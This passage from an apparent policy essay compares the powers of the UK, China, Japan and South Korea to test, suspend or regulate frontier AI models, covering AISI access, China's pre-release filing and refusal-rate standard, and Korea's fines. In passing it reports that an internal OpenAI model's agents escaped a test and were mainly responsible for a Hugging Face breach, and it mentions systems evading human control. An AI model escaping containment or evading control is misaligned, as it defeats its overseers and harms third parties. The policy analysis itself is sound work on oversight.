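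The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this arrangement in July, in evidence printed in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said that the British government was the only one outside the United States that could test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had won this access through AISI's expertise. He said he knew of no country outside the United States that had obtained such access by law.

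Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, answered that AISI hadn't been able to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had produced only interim results on two Anthropic models because it had so little time. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. But he agreed when Maynard said that Britain couldn't stop the models from being released, saying "We cannot stop those models".

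AISI also has to negotiate voluntary access again for each generation of models. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on October 12, Narayan (2026) described several weeks of talks with developers and the US government "to retain access" for AISI. The talks succeeded, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by the time of the statement. If the talks had failed, no British law would have required Google to give AISI access to the model.

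AISI itself need not become a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute argued that developers would share less with a body that could punish them. A separate body could hold the powers and act on AISI's findings, which is close to the principles-based frontier regulator that Ritchie and colleagues propose. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because developers would still know that their test results might reach the regulator.

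### The frontier bill that never came

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. By that September, according to press reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute, officials planned to make developers' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute (AISI) into a separate public body.

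In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) considered how a UK frontier AI law could apply to developers that are nearly all foreign. They suggested that Britain accept assurances from credible foreign regulators but keep a power to act in emergencies. The law would cover any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country.

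The government has not introduced the bill. As late as September 2026, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On December 6, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected both a frontier AI law and compulsory testing before release. His main reason was that developers might respond by withholding their best models from Britain (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that creating a regulator could end AISI's early access.

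Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. If EU AI regulation caused the whole difference, it affected about four more releases in every hundred. That is a real disadvantage, but far short of losing access to new models. The comparison is rough, because European privacy and competition law also delay releases, and because losing the most capable model could matter more than losing several weaker ones.

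Britain has also lost access to AI models without passing any law. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Hogue-Spears in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. An American department had cut off frontier models in Britain almost overnight. No British minister had a clear power to do that, and none could have reversed the decision. Reynolds could reasonably conclude that Britain should avoid provoking the Americans. Byrne thinks Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

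In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Byrne's committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to obtain models, require incident reports, control internal use or halt a deployment. The committee wants a general duty on developers to prevent harm as well as narrower rules. It also acknowledges Reynolds's concern that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction.

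### Regulating developers as suppliers

UK ministers who reject a frontier AI law are using a cybersecurity bill to get some of the same powers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider using those rules to collect reports of AI incidents and near misses, including cases where a system evades human control. The government tabled an amendment on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and consultation.

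Smith reads the amendment much more broadly. If an energy company relied on an AI model, the developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. Officials could then inspect the developer, make it test its models and penalize it for refusing. Smith opposes this and thinks Parliament had too little time to examine it.

If Smith is right about the wording, Britain could acquire real authority over a foreign developer without calling it frontier regulation. But that authority would depend on who bought the model. A developer could count as a critical supplier because a water company used its model to schedule repairs, while a more dangerous model with no customers in essential services could escape the rules. For example, OpenAI's internal model, which was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, had no customers.

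### China's check before release

In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, could almost certainly get the chatbot withdrawn on Tuesday. Under rules in force since August 2023, it can order a company to suspend a generative AI service in serious cases, and it can have other agencies block a service that comes from abroad. It has acted this quickly before. In July 2021, the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app over its handling of personal data, four days after Didi listed its shares in New York.

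The 2023 rules also require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government before it releases a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". This phrase covers services that could influence what people think or bring them together to act, and officials have applied it to most public chatbots. Officials can also inspect a company's training data, algorithms and safety controls. The process is intrusive, but it hasn't kept many chatbots off the market. Hogue-Spears notes that Baidu released its chatbot 16 days after the rules took effect, and that 346 services had completed the filing by April 2025.

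The assessment mostly measures whether a model avoids forbidden content. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company tests its model on at least 300 questions it should refuse, many of them political, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The model must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, so a company can't pass by making it refuse everything.

A 95% refusal rate might satisfy a censor, but it gives little protection against someone who needs only one good answer. If a model refuses a request for help with a weapon 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent, a user who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting help at least once. A refusal test also doesn't show what a model can do without its safeguards, which are easy to remove when the weights are open. To find that out, testers have to switch the safeguards off and check whether the model can break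 into a network or solve the hard steps in making a weapon.

### Adding dangerous capabilities to the filing

Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher, thinks China could add such tests without a new law. Regulators would need standards defining which models need testing and what evidence companies must file. A company would disclose how well its model could hack and how far the model could act on its own. It would file again after retraining the model or connecting it to new tools, and officials could set conditions on who could use the model.

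*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk* connects the tests to emergency planning instead. Chinese authorities are extending the country's four-phase emergency system (prevent, warn, respond and recover) to advanced AI, but they are still working out how prevention and warning would operate. The paper proposes borrowing from the safety frameworks of frontier developers outside China, which tie protective measures to test results. For example, a company might agree to offer a model that can break into a weakly defended network only through a monitored service, and not to release one that can break into a well-defended network. Reaching one of these capability levels could also trigger a warning to the authorities before any harm occurred.

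China already has broad powers to respond to emergencies. Its Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, lets governments restrict the use of equipment and close premises during a disaster or major accident, which could include shutting down a data center. A company would have little chance of getting a Chinese court to overrule such an order. But the law is written for emergencies that officials already know about.

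Since January 2026, an AI clause in China's amended Cybersecurity Law has committed the state to support AI research, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The clause gives regulators a basis for future rules, but it doesn't require developers to test anything, and they can't be fined for breaching it.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes China's most detailed document on extreme risks, the nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the CAC released in September 2025. The framework covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, open-weight models and loss of human control, and it recommends "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. An earlier version led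 within months to a plan for new standards, and some of the standards on labeling AI-generated content have since taken effect. But they also find that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind the American one.

### What the filing doesn't cover

China's 2023 rules apply to services for the Chinese public, so they exclude research and internal tools. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped from a test as OpenAI's did, the developer wouldn't have had to file anything about the model beforehand. Officials could investigate the break-in under ordinary cybersecurity law, but only after somebody noticed it. Adding capability tests to the filing wouldn't close this gap, because the tests would come just before public release.

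Open-weight models are a second problem, since publishing a file may not count as offering a service. Hogue-Spears expects open release to be Beijing's hardest decision, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published, yet open-weight models are China's most successful way of spreading its technology abroad.

Chinese officials have begun to intervene earlier for strategic reasons. In mid-2026 the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The aim was to keep valuable technology in China, but the government can evidently get involved before release, and such meetings could also address safety.

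### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full force since September 2025, sets up a headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to write a national AI plan. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but the act doesn't authorize fines or bans on models. If improper development or use of AI violates people's rights, the government can study the case and give the company guidance or advice. For example, it could ask a developer to withdraw a chatbot, but the developer could refuse.

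Unusually, the act covers research and development as well as use, so officials could examine a case where an AI system escaped from a test and caused harm. The Chinese filing rules don't address such cases. Officials would need the company's cooperation, since under the act they can't search its offices or punish it for withholding records.

In practice, the Japanese government has relied on public requests. In October 2025 it asked OpenAI to stop its video generator, Sora 2, from imitating Japanese anime characters. In January 2026 it asked X to prevent Grok from making sexual images of real people. X restricted Grok that month, but regulators in many countries were pressing it at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the Japanese act made a difference. Requests probably work best on companies with a reputation to protect in Japan.

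Another Japanese law, passed in May 2025, might be more useful. It allows the police and the military to disable servers involved in a serious cyberattack, even if the servers are abroad. Legislators had hostile hackers in mind, but officials could plausibly use it against AI agents attacking a power company. They couldn't use it to withdraw a model that was merely capable of such an attack.

### South Korea's small fines

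South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, and is much closer to the European model. Developers of the most powerful systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The computing threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as SB 53's, and a system must also meet other criteria, such as a serious potential effect on people's lives or rights. When the act took effect, officials said that no existing model qualified, so the duty most relevant to frontier safety did not initially apply to any developer.

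The ministry can demand records and inspect a company's premises. If the company has broken the act, for instance by never assessing the risk of hacking, the ministry can order it to stop or correct the breach. The act doesn't clearly let the ministry withdraw a dangerous model whose developer followed the rules.

The ministry can fine a company for breaking the safety duty only if the company then disobeys an order to comply. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in every 13 seconds. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and to investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as a death. No one will therefore be able to judge how the ministry uses its penalties until 2027 at the earliest.

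South Korea, like the EU, requires some foreign developers to appoint a local representative. The duty applies to larger companies, for example those with a million daily users in the country. If the representative breaks its duties under the act, the law treats the breach as the company's own. A company that appoints nobody risks only another small fine.

South Korea's privacy regulator has had more effect on a foreign developer than the country's AI act has. In February 2025, within weeks of its chatbot becoming popular, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the regulator's recommendation. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open, so even this intervention only slowed the chatbot's spread. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without proper consent. Downloads resumed in late April.

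### Joining expertise to power

| | Who could stop the chatbot on Tuesday? | Who tests for dangerous capabilities? | Is a model used only internally covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Ministers, if untested emergency powers apply | AISI, with the developer's consent | No |
| China | The CAC | Developers and research institutes, with no general legal duty | Not by the filing rules |
| Japan | Nobody, under the AI act | A government institute, with the developer's consent | Yes, but officials can only advise |
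| South Korea | The science ministry, if the developer broke the act | The developer, if its system meets the criteria | Unclear |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of the world's best government testers, but it has no power to stop a release. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has that power, but it mainly checks for forbidden content. If a chatbot passed that check and nobody tested its hacking ability, the CAC might have no reason to block it until after an attack. China's gap looks legally easier to close, because regulators could issue a new testing standard under existing rules, while British ministers would need Parliament to pass a law that the ministers have just rejected. Good tests would still be hard to build, since AISI took three years and a large budget to develop its own.

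A power to suspend a model is also dangerous, because officials who can withdraw a chatbot overnight for helping hackers can also withdraw it for criticizing them. The Chinese rules openly serve that purpose. A British version could require written evidence from AISI, expire after a few weeks, and allow a quick appeal to a judge. This would be more predictable than a power ministers had to improvise under the Civil Contingencies Act, and developers would know in advance what could trigger it.

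None of these governments could remove an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that Britain must therefore prepare to withstand dangerous models as well as assess them. The British government has used AI to find 1,352 security flaws in its own software. Fixing flaws helps against hacking, whichever country the model comes from, but not against a model that helps somebody make a pathogen. To address that risk, a government would have to act before the developer published the weights.
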